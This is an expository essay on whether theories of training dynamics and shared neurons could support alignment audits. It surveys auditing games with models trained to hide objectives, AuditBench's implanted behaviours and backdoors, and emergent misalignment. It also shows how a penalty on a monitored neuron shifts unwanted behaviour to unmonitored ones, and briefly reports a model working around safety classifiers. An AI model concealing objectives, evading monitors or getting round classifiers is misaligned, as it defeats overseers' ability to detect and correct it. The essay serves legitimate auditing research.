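Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score responses during reinforcement learning, and they had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, using tools that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

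People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many parallel agents found it in 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding it. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

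*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. The team taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per investigation.

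| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with an auxiliary model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's response, with the same help | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

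The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. Five others do: two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations into token predictions), and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On the easiest group of models, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. None of the five examines single MLP neurons.

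Developers use similar methods. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence each other and the output. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers compared the model's internals at different stages of training and ran tests in which they suppressed its representations of evaluation awareness. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one sparse autoencoder had features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

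So far, interpretability seems to serve mainly as a check on other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts its analysis of model internals in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Its executive summary attributes the main alignment findings to automated behavioural tests, monitoring of internal use and outside testers. The monitoring caught rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers while trying to complete a user's task.

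### Reusing labels from earlier models

If researchers had labelled several thousand shared neurons, an auditor could start with those labels when examining a new model. With a theory of training, the auditor could use the model's training recipe to predict which labels would apply.

Labelling neurons has become cheap, though. Dravid and colleagues had a language model read the 20 passages that most activate a neuron and summarise the concept in fewer than ten words. If each passage has 100 tokens and the labelling model costs $1 per million tokens, labelling all 2 million neurons of their largest models would cost about $4,000. Many of these labels would be poor, because most neurons are polysemantic. But the theory covers only the shared neurons, which are also the easiest to label from scratch.

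Auditors also have a reason to distrust a label that comes from theory. The label is reliable only if training went as the theory describes, and auditors are looking for models whose training went wrong in some unknown way. An auditor with access to the new model's activations could easily check the label against them, but then the theory would have saved only the work of thinking of the label.

AuditBench includes something close to a test of reused labels. It used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, before the audited versions of that model existed. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the agent the autoencoder's 50 most active features at each token of 50 general prompts, after filtering out tokens whose features had no common theme. Overall, this helped the agent little.

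In one failure, the agent had an accurate feature label but needed a better idea of how to use it. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. In these models, the autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw the label, then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

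### A baseline of expected neurons

With a theory of training, researchers could list the neurons that an ordinary training run should produce. An auditor could then flag every neuron that isn't on the list. At present, the closest substitute is the set of neurons that have counterparts in other models.

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons. Nandan and colleagues found that 5.71 percent of them, or about 2,105, were universal three quarters of the way through training. An auditor who flags all the others has about 34,800 neurons to examine.

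| Cutoff for a universal neuron | Universal | Flagged | How much a flag raises the chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 888 | 35,976 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2,105 | 34,759 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 4,177 | 32,687 | 13% |

The last column assumes the best case, in which the problem involves only unshared neurons. Suppose ten neurons implement a hidden objective. An auditor who picks neurons at random finds, on average, one of the ten in every 3,686 examined, or one in every 3,476 with the flags. If each neuron takes a minute to examine, the flags save 35 of the 614 hours needed to examine every neuron.

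Using more reference models would shorten the list of flagged neurons, but not by enough. Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time. Even if four reference models each matched a different 5.71 percent of the neurons, 77 percent would remain flagged. The actual share would be higher, because a neuron with a counterpart in one model usually has one in the others.

The flags become even less useful in larger models, because the shared fraction falls. Suppose the number of universal neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, an exponent within the range that Dravid and colleagues measured for Rosetta neurons. A model with 50 times as many neurons as GPT-2 Small would then have about 22,000 universal neurons and 1.82 million others, and a flag would raise the chance of a problem by only 1.2 percent. In the capacity-allocation model, the shared fraction keeps falling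 as networks grow.

The baseline works much better for finding expected neurons that are missing. Suppose a theory gives each of 1,000 neurons a 0.99 probability of appearing in a normal model. About ten will be missing by chance, which is few enough to examine easily, and more than 20 would be very unusual if the neurons are independent. But a hidden objective presumably adds something to a model, and there is little reason to think it would remove neurons for commas or JavaScript.

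Missing neurons might be more useful for checking what a developer says about its data. Suppose a developer reports having removed virology papers from the training text. According to the theory, a neuron for viral proteins forms with probability 0.97 if the papers were in the data and 0.02 if they weren't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the papers were still there, finding the neuron should raise that estimate to about 84 percent. Asking the model about viral proteins would be simpler, but might reveal nothing if the developer has trained it to refuse such questions. A list of neurons that usually recur would not be enough for this check, because the auditor needs to predict which neurons form from particular training data.

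For most purposes, an earlier version of the same model is a better baseline, and the developer already has one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others (2025), in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A theoretical baseline would be most useful when outside auditors don't have an earlier version, or when the problem arose in pretraining and no clean version exists.

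### How much of the model do we understand?

Anthropic names validation as one of the two main challenges for alignment audits, because auditors can't easily tell whether they have missed something. If a theory predicted everything a network should contain, auditors could calculate the share they have identified and report that they understand, say, 60 percent of the model.

That percentage depends enormously on what we count. The capacity-allocation model makes this easy to calculate. For a network of 10,000 neurons, with the same budget and threshold as in the earlier example, we can compare the shared neurons' share of all neurons with their features' share of total importance:

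| Importance exponent $\beta$ | Shared neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | about 50 | 0.5% | about 99% |
| 1.4 | about 150 | 1.5% | about 89% |

With $\beta = 2$, an auditor who had labelled all the shared neurons could claim to understand 0.5 percent of the network or 99 percent of what matters in it, depending on the measure.

The higher figure would be seriously misleading in a safety audit. Importance depends on the average loss, and a hidden objective can have almost no effect on that. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. If the trigger appears in one document in a million and raises the loss there from 2 to 7, the average loss rises from 2 to 2.000005. The features behind the backdoor would be far down the ranking, among those the auditor has not identified.

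An auditor could instead measure importance on inputs where mistakes are dangerous, such as requests to change a computer's security settings. This would be better, but the auditor would have to know which inputs to include, and the designer of a backdoor chooses a trigger that nobody would think of. One of the behaviours in AuditBench is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

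Another problem is that Dravid and colleagues have no estimate of how many features a network represents. They assume only that it represents more features than it has neurons, and that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. They also don't regard Rosetta neurons as a map of everything that models have in common, since some shared computation may take place in attention heads, circuits or groups of directions.

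Auditing games provide a more direct estimate, because they measure what fraction of known problems an audit finds. The fraction of neurons or features with labels doesn't tell us this. One of Anthropic's agents, which tests a model through hundreds of conversations, found seven of ten implanted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 35 to 93 percent, and real problems may be harder to find than implanted ones.

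### Advance notice of units worth monitoring

A developer who knew before training that a model would probably have a unit for detecting when nobody is watching, for example, could prepare to monitor that unit. Such forecasts are likely to be weakest for units that first become useful during reinforcement learning. But many concepts relevant to safety are common in ordinary text, so a theory of pretraining might predict some of the units for them.

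A list of features that the training recipe should produce could give auditors a checklist of hypotheses. AuditBench provides some support for this use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents can usually check a hypothesis easily but struggle to come up with the right one. However, the list would also contain thousands of harmless features. An auditor would still have to decide which features could matter for safety, and one who can already do that could list them without the theory.

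Researchers can also build a monitor without knowing in advance which neurons will form. As soon as the model exists, they can calculate a direction for evaluation awareness, for example, whether or not a single neuron represents it. Monitoring a direction takes one weighted sum per token, so monitoring a neuron instead would save little computation.

A dynamical theory could help more with what happens when training acts on the monitored unit. Suppose two neurons can both contribute to some unwanted behaviour, by amounts $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the training data reward a total contribution of $s$. A developer monitors the first neuron and adds a penalty on its activity:

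$$\tfrac12\,(s-u_1-u_2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,u_1^2.$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the minimum is at $u_1=0$ and $u_2=s$. The monitored neuron becomes silent, but the behaviour is as strong as before.

This static calculation doesn't show how long the change takes. If the second neuron follows the growth law of the deep linear network and starts from a small value $u_0$, it needs at least $\ln(s/u_0)/(2\eta s)$ to take over half the behaviour. With $s=\eta=1$, that is about 3.5 time units from a start of 0.001 and 6.9 from a start of one millionth. A short round of training with the penalty could therefore reduce the behaviour, but longer training could restore it in a neuron that nobody monitors. With a theory that predicted this delay in a real model, developers could tell how long they can train before a monitor becomes unreliable. The theory would have to cover post-training as well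 as the formation of the original units.

### Would a hidden objective use shared features?

All four uses face the same objection. Shared neurons are by definition the ones that appear in many models, and most models don't have the hidden objective or backdoor that an auditor is looking for. A theory that covers only what models have in common would therefore miss both. This objection is strongest for backdoors with arbitrary triggers, because nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to form a neuron for a meaningless string of characters that only an attacker knows.

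The best reply is that a new objective may rely largely on features the model already has. A model that secretly favours one country needs to recognise that country, judge what would help it and write persuasively. It probably learned to do all of this in pretraining, so fine-tuning could connect these abilities in a new way without creating many new features.

For example, some of the models in AuditBench are sceptical of AI regulation when they discuss specific legislation. In a case study of one of them, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 when it also had the sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy. Any model trained on web text would plausibly have features for these subjects, but in this model they were active on general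 prompts with no obvious connection to regulation.

A gap between 1 out of 16 and 8 out of 16 would arise by luck in less than 1 percent of comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues had 56 models to choose from, so they might have found one such gap even if the autoencoder were useless. The content of the features makes luck a less likely explanation. Activation oracles did better, with 14 out of 16.

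Research on emergent misalignment offers stronger evidence that different models reuse the same features. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in general. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from one such model. Removing this direction from the hidden states of other fine-tuned versions, including some trained on different data, also greatly reduced their misaligned behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that seem to represent a misaligned character, and they controlled the behaviour by increasing or reducing the features' activity.

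These results make it plausible that problems with different causes can have a common internal sign. They don't show that such signs are universal across pretraining runs. Soligo and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained weights, so they would share a direction for misalignment even if that direction were an accident of one run. Testing for universality would require repeating the experiment with models pretrained from different seeds and checking whether a direction translated from one model to another still works. The findings also concern directions, which may not correspond to individual neurons.

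If hidden objectives do reuse shared features, an auditor should look for expected neurons that are active at the wrong time, rather than for unshared neurons. The auditor could run a fixed set of ordinary prompts through GPT-2 Small and check whether any of its roughly 2,105 universal neurons is unusually active.

To do this, the auditor must know how much activity is normal. Suppose the auditor has five reference models and the audited model is no different from them. Each neuron then has a one in six chance of being more active in the audited model than in all five others, so flagging every such neuron gives about 350 false alarms. Reducing these to about two with the same rule would take roughly a thousand reference models. Assuming that activity follows a bell curve would reduce the number needed, but at frontier scale even a handful of separate training runs is too expensive.

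The most convincing use for a dynamical theory in an audit is predicting how much a neuron's activity varies between seeds, which would let an auditor set a threshold from a single model. No existing derivation predicts this variation for a language model, and auditors would need to know it after post-training, when they examine the model. Comparing the model with its own earlier version is an easier alternative, at least for problems that post-training introduces.

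### Training networks to be easier to read

A theory could also help shape networks during training, the one practical use that Dravid and colleagues suggest. They don't specify an objective or regulariser for this, but a network with more readable neurons would directly help an auditor.

In the GPT-2 example, for instance, the theory would improve an auditor's odds of finding neurons involved in a hidden objective. If training could make 80 percent of the neurons readable, about 7,400 would remain unreadable. If the objective involved only those, each would be five times as likely to be part of it as a neuron chosen at random from the whole model. If the objective involved readable neurons instead, an auditor might see it directly.

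OpenAI researchers have tried something similar without a theory of shared neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread a feature over many neurons. For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need and examined the rest.

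A person can follow the model's whole computation in one task, which is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark.

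At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights are easier to interpret but predict text less well. A larger network can be more capable and equally interpretable, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. GPT-2 Small, by comparison, has roughly 124 million parameters. Sparse weights are also inefficient on current hardware, which is built for dense matrices, so a developer couldn't train a frontier model this way at an acceptable cost.

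Their method also shows that researchers can design for interpretability without deriving anything, though a theory might help them find a more efficient way. In Kunin and colleagues' framework for small networks, a squaring nonlinearity lets one neuron learn nearly all of a feature, whereas neurons that behave linearly near zero share it. This suggests choosing a nonlinearity that is curved near zero. But the same growth law indicates that this would slow learning. With equal utility and learning rate, and $\eta U=1$, a neuron with a starting size of 0.01 takes 2.3 time units to reach size 1 in the linear case and 33 in the squared one, so the network would take about 14 times as long to start using each feature.

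Nobody knows whether either effect survives in a transformer trained with Adam. One could test this by training small models that differ only in their nonlinearity and counting the shared neurons. The count alone wouldn't be enough, because DINOv3 suggests that added constraints can disrupt the usual pattern of shared neurons, and a neuron can be readable without a counterpart in another model. A better test for auditing would implant the AuditBench behaviours in both kinds of model and see whether investigators find more of them in the one designed to be readable.

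## Can the derivation be done for frontier-scale training, and what is left if it cannot?

Frontier models are the largest and most capable models of their day. Developers train them in several stages, and many researchers doubt that anyone could derive the resulting neurons. Some of their objections apply only to predicting particular neurons, while others also apply to predicting averages, such as the number of neurons that two models share.

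### Gradient descent can carry out any computation

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) shows how to take any algorithm that can find good weights for a network and add layers so that a form of gradient descent runs the algorithm step by step. Each state of the algorithm corresponds to one corner of a simplex, a shape like a triangle but with any number of corners. Welper shapes the loss so that each training step moves the weights to the corner for the algorithm's next state. When the algorithm halts, a final step switches the original network back on with the weights that the algorithm found.

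Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no substantial shortcut, and one could build such a computation into a network with Welper's method. A theory that covers every possible network therefore cannot be much faster than training. Even an average such as the final loss would be no easier to predict for that network, because it depends on the result of the computation.

Nobody trains networks like this, though. Welper describes the added layers as carefully handcrafted, and no gradient passes through the original network during training.

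Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, similarly prove that stochastic gradient descent with one training example per step can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, to almost the same accuracy. This proof also needs a specially designed network and starting weights.

They also prove a limit on gradient descent with many examples per step, which is closer to ordinary training. Suppose the network has to learn a function $F$ drawn at random from some class, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$. The cross-predictability measures how strongly two functions from the class typically correlate:

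$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[F(x)F'(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

If each step averages over $m$ examples and adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the weights, the network's accuracy is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $J$ adds up the sizes of the steps that training would take on random labels. An accuracy of ½ is no better than guessing.

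For example, suppose the target function is the product of $k$ out of 100 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The cross-predictability is about 1 in 5,000 when $k=2$ and about 1 in 17 trillion when $k=10$. Abbe and Sandon explain that gradient descent in effect checks how well the network and slight variations of it correlate with the target, then moves towards better correlation. If none of the variations correlates noticeably, the network hardly learns.

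Frontier developers use large batches and random starting weights, but they don't add noise to every step, so the bound doesn't apply directly. Still, the reasoning behind it suggests that ordinary training mostly learns what it can reach by following correlations in the data. This is encouraging for theorists because, in the solved cases, they can predict the order of learning from such correlations.

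### Finding circuits is hard, but matching neurons is not

Another hardness result concerns networks that have finished training. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study searches for circuits, the parts of a network that produce some behaviour. One such search looks for a set of at most $u$ neurons in an MLP that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. They prove that many of these searches are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help in general, and many of the searches stay hard even if an approximate answer is good enough. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, since GPT-2 medium has about $2\times10^{43}$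 sets of ten neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier searches that are still useful. One looks for a circuit that may contain unnecessary neurons but has at least one known neuron whose removal destroys the behaviour. To find such a circuit, we can put the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them. The behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so a binary search can find a step at which it disappears. In GPT-2 medium this takes about 17 tests.

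These results limit what an auditor could gain from a derivation. Even with a complete list of neurons and labels, the auditor would still have to work out which neurons jointly produce a behaviour. The results don't affect the counting of shared neurons, because both matching tests compare neurons two at a time. The proofs concern the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be easier to analyse. But Adolfi and colleagues cite experiments in which current search methods give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce what the model does.

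There may be no single correct circuit to find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a common search method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches on varied inputs can return structurally different circuits that do the same job. It also describes earlier work on small networks for logical functions, in which the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Neurons are a better target for a theory in this respect because the architecture determines what counts as a neuron.

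### A theory has to include the data

A language model has a neuron for JavaScript only because its training text contains JavaScript, so a theory that predicts this neuron needs information about the text. Karkada and colleagues' theory of word2vec-like models uses how often each pair of words occurs together. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 50 million numbers. Transformers can learn much longer patterns, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five. Hardly any of these occur, but a theorist would have to know which of their statistics matter, and extracting those from the text might take as much work as training the model.

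The need for data is a much smaller problem for averages. Cagnetta and colleagues needed only two measured exponents to predict how the loss of small transformers falls as the amount of text grows. In the capacity-allocation model, one exponent determines how fast the number of shared neurons grows. Simon and colleagues observe that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, but which statistics these are is still an open question.

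Their paper prompted a debate about data under a LessWrong review titled *Quick Paper Review*. One commenter argued that researchers should look for the explanation in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble with frontier models. The reviewer replied that the network and the training procedure matter too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice than a theory of learning. The experiments with Muon support the reviewer's first point, since changing only the optimiser changed the features that networks relied on.

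### Several stages, large steps and secret recipes

Most derivations assume one dataset, one loss and infinitely small training steps, but frontier developers take large steps, change the data between stages and often finish with reinforcement learning.

Theorists have made progress on step size. Suppose the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so $w$ oscillates with growing size if $h$ is larger than $2/\eta$. When researchers train a typical network on its full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there, which is about 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Simon and colleagues describe recent work showing that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely follows this training throughout, for several optimisers. Nobody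 has fully extended this result to small batches and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. According to Simon and colleagues, it is still unclear why Adam and Muon work better than plain gradient descent on large language models.

Training in stages creates a different difficulty, because any errors in the theory of earlier stages carry over to the theory of the last one. Fine-tuning may be the easiest stage to describe. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens close to the regime in which training hardly changes what neurons respond to. They leave open whether solvable models can cover reinforcement learning.

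These complications affect averages as well as particular neurons. If an extra constraint in the training objective is what disrupts the growth curve in DINOv3, a new training stage could do the same in a language model. A theory of pretraining might then predict the wrong number of shared neurons for the finished assistant.

Secrecy also affects both kinds of prediction, because even averages depend on the training recipe. But the developer knows the recipe, so secrecy doesn't make a derivation impossible. Outside theorists can work with open models such as Pythia, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

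### The case for a theory of averages

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory of averages learning mechanics and base their optimism on five lines of research:

- Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks often become easier to describe in the limit of infinite width or depth.
- Simple laws connect measurable quantities, such as loss and compute.
- Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training.
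- Different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

The goal of this programme is to predict typical cases, so worst-case proofs don't undermine it. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, such as Welper's.

In one analogy, learning mechanics is like physics, mechanistic interpretability is like biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is like psychology. On this view, a theory of learning alone can't reveal what a neuron means. But researchers could use it to explain how mechanisms form during training and to test assumptions behind interpretability work, such as that features are directions or that a mechanism sits in a few identifiable parts of the network. In return, interpretability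 researchers discover phenomena for the theory to explain, such as shared neurons.

Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they expect theories of its parts to be useful sooner. Some sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that other major sciences also took decades.

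They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that human experts will probably work alongside AI for some time, and that human oversight of AI would benefit from a theory people can follow. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful the present theory is. An AI system attempting the derivation would still need the training data and recipe, just as human theorists do.

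A successful theory of averages could still miss the shared neurons. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists that real networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones. On this view, theorists can study the infinite network's whole population of neurons and treat a real network's differences from it as errors. But the fraction of neurons that are shared shrinks as networks grow, and if the growth curve continues indefinitely, that fraction is zero in the infinite network. A description of the infinite network's population would then leave shared neurons out, unless their activations grow enough to make up for their rarity, as the activations for the most important features do in the capacity-allocation model. To predict how many shared neurons there are, a theory would have to describe how finite networks differ from the infinite one.

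### Learning rates that transfer from small models to large ones

The best example of a theory that still holds for large models concerns hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, that engineers choose before training. Trying many learning rates on a frontier model would be far too expensive. In 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used infinite-width analysis to work out how the settings should change with a network's width, so that engineers can tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one.

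A rough calculation shows how this works for a hidden layer. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are about $1/\sqrt n$ in size with random signs, so the terms largely cancel and the sum stays around 1 at any width. One step of Adam then changes each weight by about $\eta$. On inputs similar to those it has just seen, these changes all push the sum in the same direction, so together they change it by about $\eta n$. At a fixed learning rate, the neurons of a wide enough network would change too violently. If the learning rate falls too quickly with width, they hardly learn anything. To keep the change the same at every width, we need

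$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0}{n}.$$

An engineer who finds that 0.01 works best for a width of 256 should therefore use about 0.0003 for a width of 8,192.

The full method, µP, has separate rules for different kinds of layer. In a comparison that Simon and colleagues reprint, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as the model gets wider under the standard rules but stays nearly constant under µP. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining.

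The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but the width of real models is much smaller than the size of their datasets. The method works only if the best settings stop changing at widths that are practical to test. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings.

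Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found in 2023 that networks of different widths also learn in similar ways when their settings follow such rules. On a fairly easy image task, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss throughout training and made similar predictions for individual test images. On harder tasks, including language modelling, the networks became less alike later in training.

Part of this difference was random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to width, so averaging the outputs of eight networks of width 512 should leave as much variation as a single network of width 4,096. But Vyas and colleagues found that averages of narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network. The difference is therefore partly systematic, as one would expect if wide networks learn features that narrow ones don't.

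Neither result shows that the same neurons form at different widths. The rule for the learning rate depends on how much a typical neuron's activation changes, whatever the neuron responds to. Vyas and colleagues did find that internal representations were consistent across widths, but researchers usually measure this with averages over neurons, such as the similarity of a layer's activations for two inputs:

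$$K(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j(x)\,a_j(x').$$

Rotating the activations doesn't change $K$, so two networks can agree on it perfectly without sharing a single neuron.

µP could still improve experiments on shared neurons. In families such as Pythia, larger models use smaller learning rates, so a change in the number of shared neurons may partly reflect how strongly each model's neurons learned. Researchers could train a family of small models with µP, match their neurons across widths, and see whether the growth exponent is still between 0.5 and 0.7.

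### Has theory helped with frontier models?

*Quick Paper Review* recommends Simon and colleagues' survey but considers the applications weak. The reviewer thinks research on learning mechanics has mainly explained phenomena that were already known. µP is the notable exception, but in the reviewer's view engineers could have found even its rules by experiment or from a toy model. The calculation with $n$ inputs suggests that this is at least partly true.

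The reviewer also concludes from talking to deep learning engineers that academic theories of learning have not been useful for large language models. But Imbue, the company where Simon works, says in its summary of Simon and colleagues' paper that developers now use µP in production-scale training of language models. Imbue has an interest in that claim, and neither Imbue nor the reviewer names the developers or engineers they refer to.

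In the comments, the reviewer cites toy models of superposition, whose mathematics is much simpler, as an example. These led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one frontier developer uses in production. This suggests that researchers might get most of the practical benefit from simple models long before anyone completes a derivation, though it doesn't show that a derivation is impossible.

More importantly for auditors, the review argues that learning mechanics cannot help us understand the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it can hardly serve as a rigorous auditing tool. Simon and colleagues would probably agree, since they leave such algorithms to interpretability researchers.

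### Laws for what happens inside networks

Researchers can look for regularities inside networks without deriving them, as they did with the growth curve for shared neurons. Simon and colleagues describe several others. In a classifier with $C$ classes, the average activations for the classes spread out evenly in the last hidden layer by the end of training, so that any two of them, measured from their common centre, have a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. In large language models, each layer reduces a measure of prediction error by about the same factor. If the factor were 0.9, ten layers would reduce the error to about 35 percent of its initial value.

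There is even an exact law for single neurons. Take a neuron that uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling its input weights (including the bias) and halving its output weights doesn't change what it contributes to the network. Because of this symmetry, gradient flow keeps the difference

$$\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

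constant throughout training, whatever the data. If a neuron starts with input weights of length 3 and output weights of length 1, the difference is 8. When its output weights reach length 4, its input weights must have length $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. This is a precise prediction about an individual neuron in a network of any size, but it reveals nothing about what the neuron responds to. GPT-2's nonlinearity also lacks this symmetry, and even in ReLU networks, training with finite steps breaks the law slightly.

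### Singular learning theory and the "embryology" of a model

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory relates learning to the geometry of the loss. Jesse Hoogland and others have built a research programme on it, called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, for which $n$ training examples make some regions of possible weights more probable than others. Each region has a cost of approximately

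$$nL + \lambda\log n,$$

and regions with a lower cost are more probable. $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity and is small if many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

With few examples, a Bayesian learner can favor a simple but inaccurate solution. With more examples, it switches to a more accurate and complex one. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its $\lambda$ is 50 higher, the switch happens at about 55,000 examples. The theory suggests that networks learn in distinct stages. But gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and $\lambda$ is a single number for a whole region of parameter space, so it doesn't identify any neurons.

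*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) uses related measurements to follow how parts of a network specialise. The model has 3 million parameters and two attention layers of eight heads each, with no MLP layers. The paper calculates a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context. This measures whether small changes to the head's weights that harm the model overall also make the token especially hard to predict. If they do, the head probably helps to predict the token. If those changes make the token easier to predict, the head probably hinders its prediction.

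Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, which Wang and colleagues use to place it on a two-dimensional map. After 900 training steps, 98.8 percent of the variation lies along one axis, which roughly measures whether the heads in general help or oppose the token. By the end of training, after 49,900 steps, this share has fallen to 95.2 percent, and numbers, word endings and repeated sequences occupy different areas of the map. Spaces and line breaks form a separate fin, which led the team to a previously unknown structure that counts such tokens. They made maps for four models with different seeds and describe the overall structure and development as remarkably similar.

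The similarity across seeds is mostly visual and concerns attention heads, but researchers can calculate a susceptibility for any set of weights, including those of a single MLP neuron. They could then match neurons in different models by the tokens they help to predict, which researchers can't identify with the existing tests based on activations. They could also apply the method to the first 100,000 steps of GPT-2's training, where no one has yet observed how universal neurons form. Doing this for thousands of neurons might take a lot of compute, because estimating a susceptibility requires sampling many variations of the weights.

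### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they need to understand. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe and measure progress on concrete test tasks. Researchers who work this way would lose little if nobody ever derived shared neurons from training dynamics. They could match neurons between two models, check whether the matches help with a task, and switch to a simpler method if they don't.

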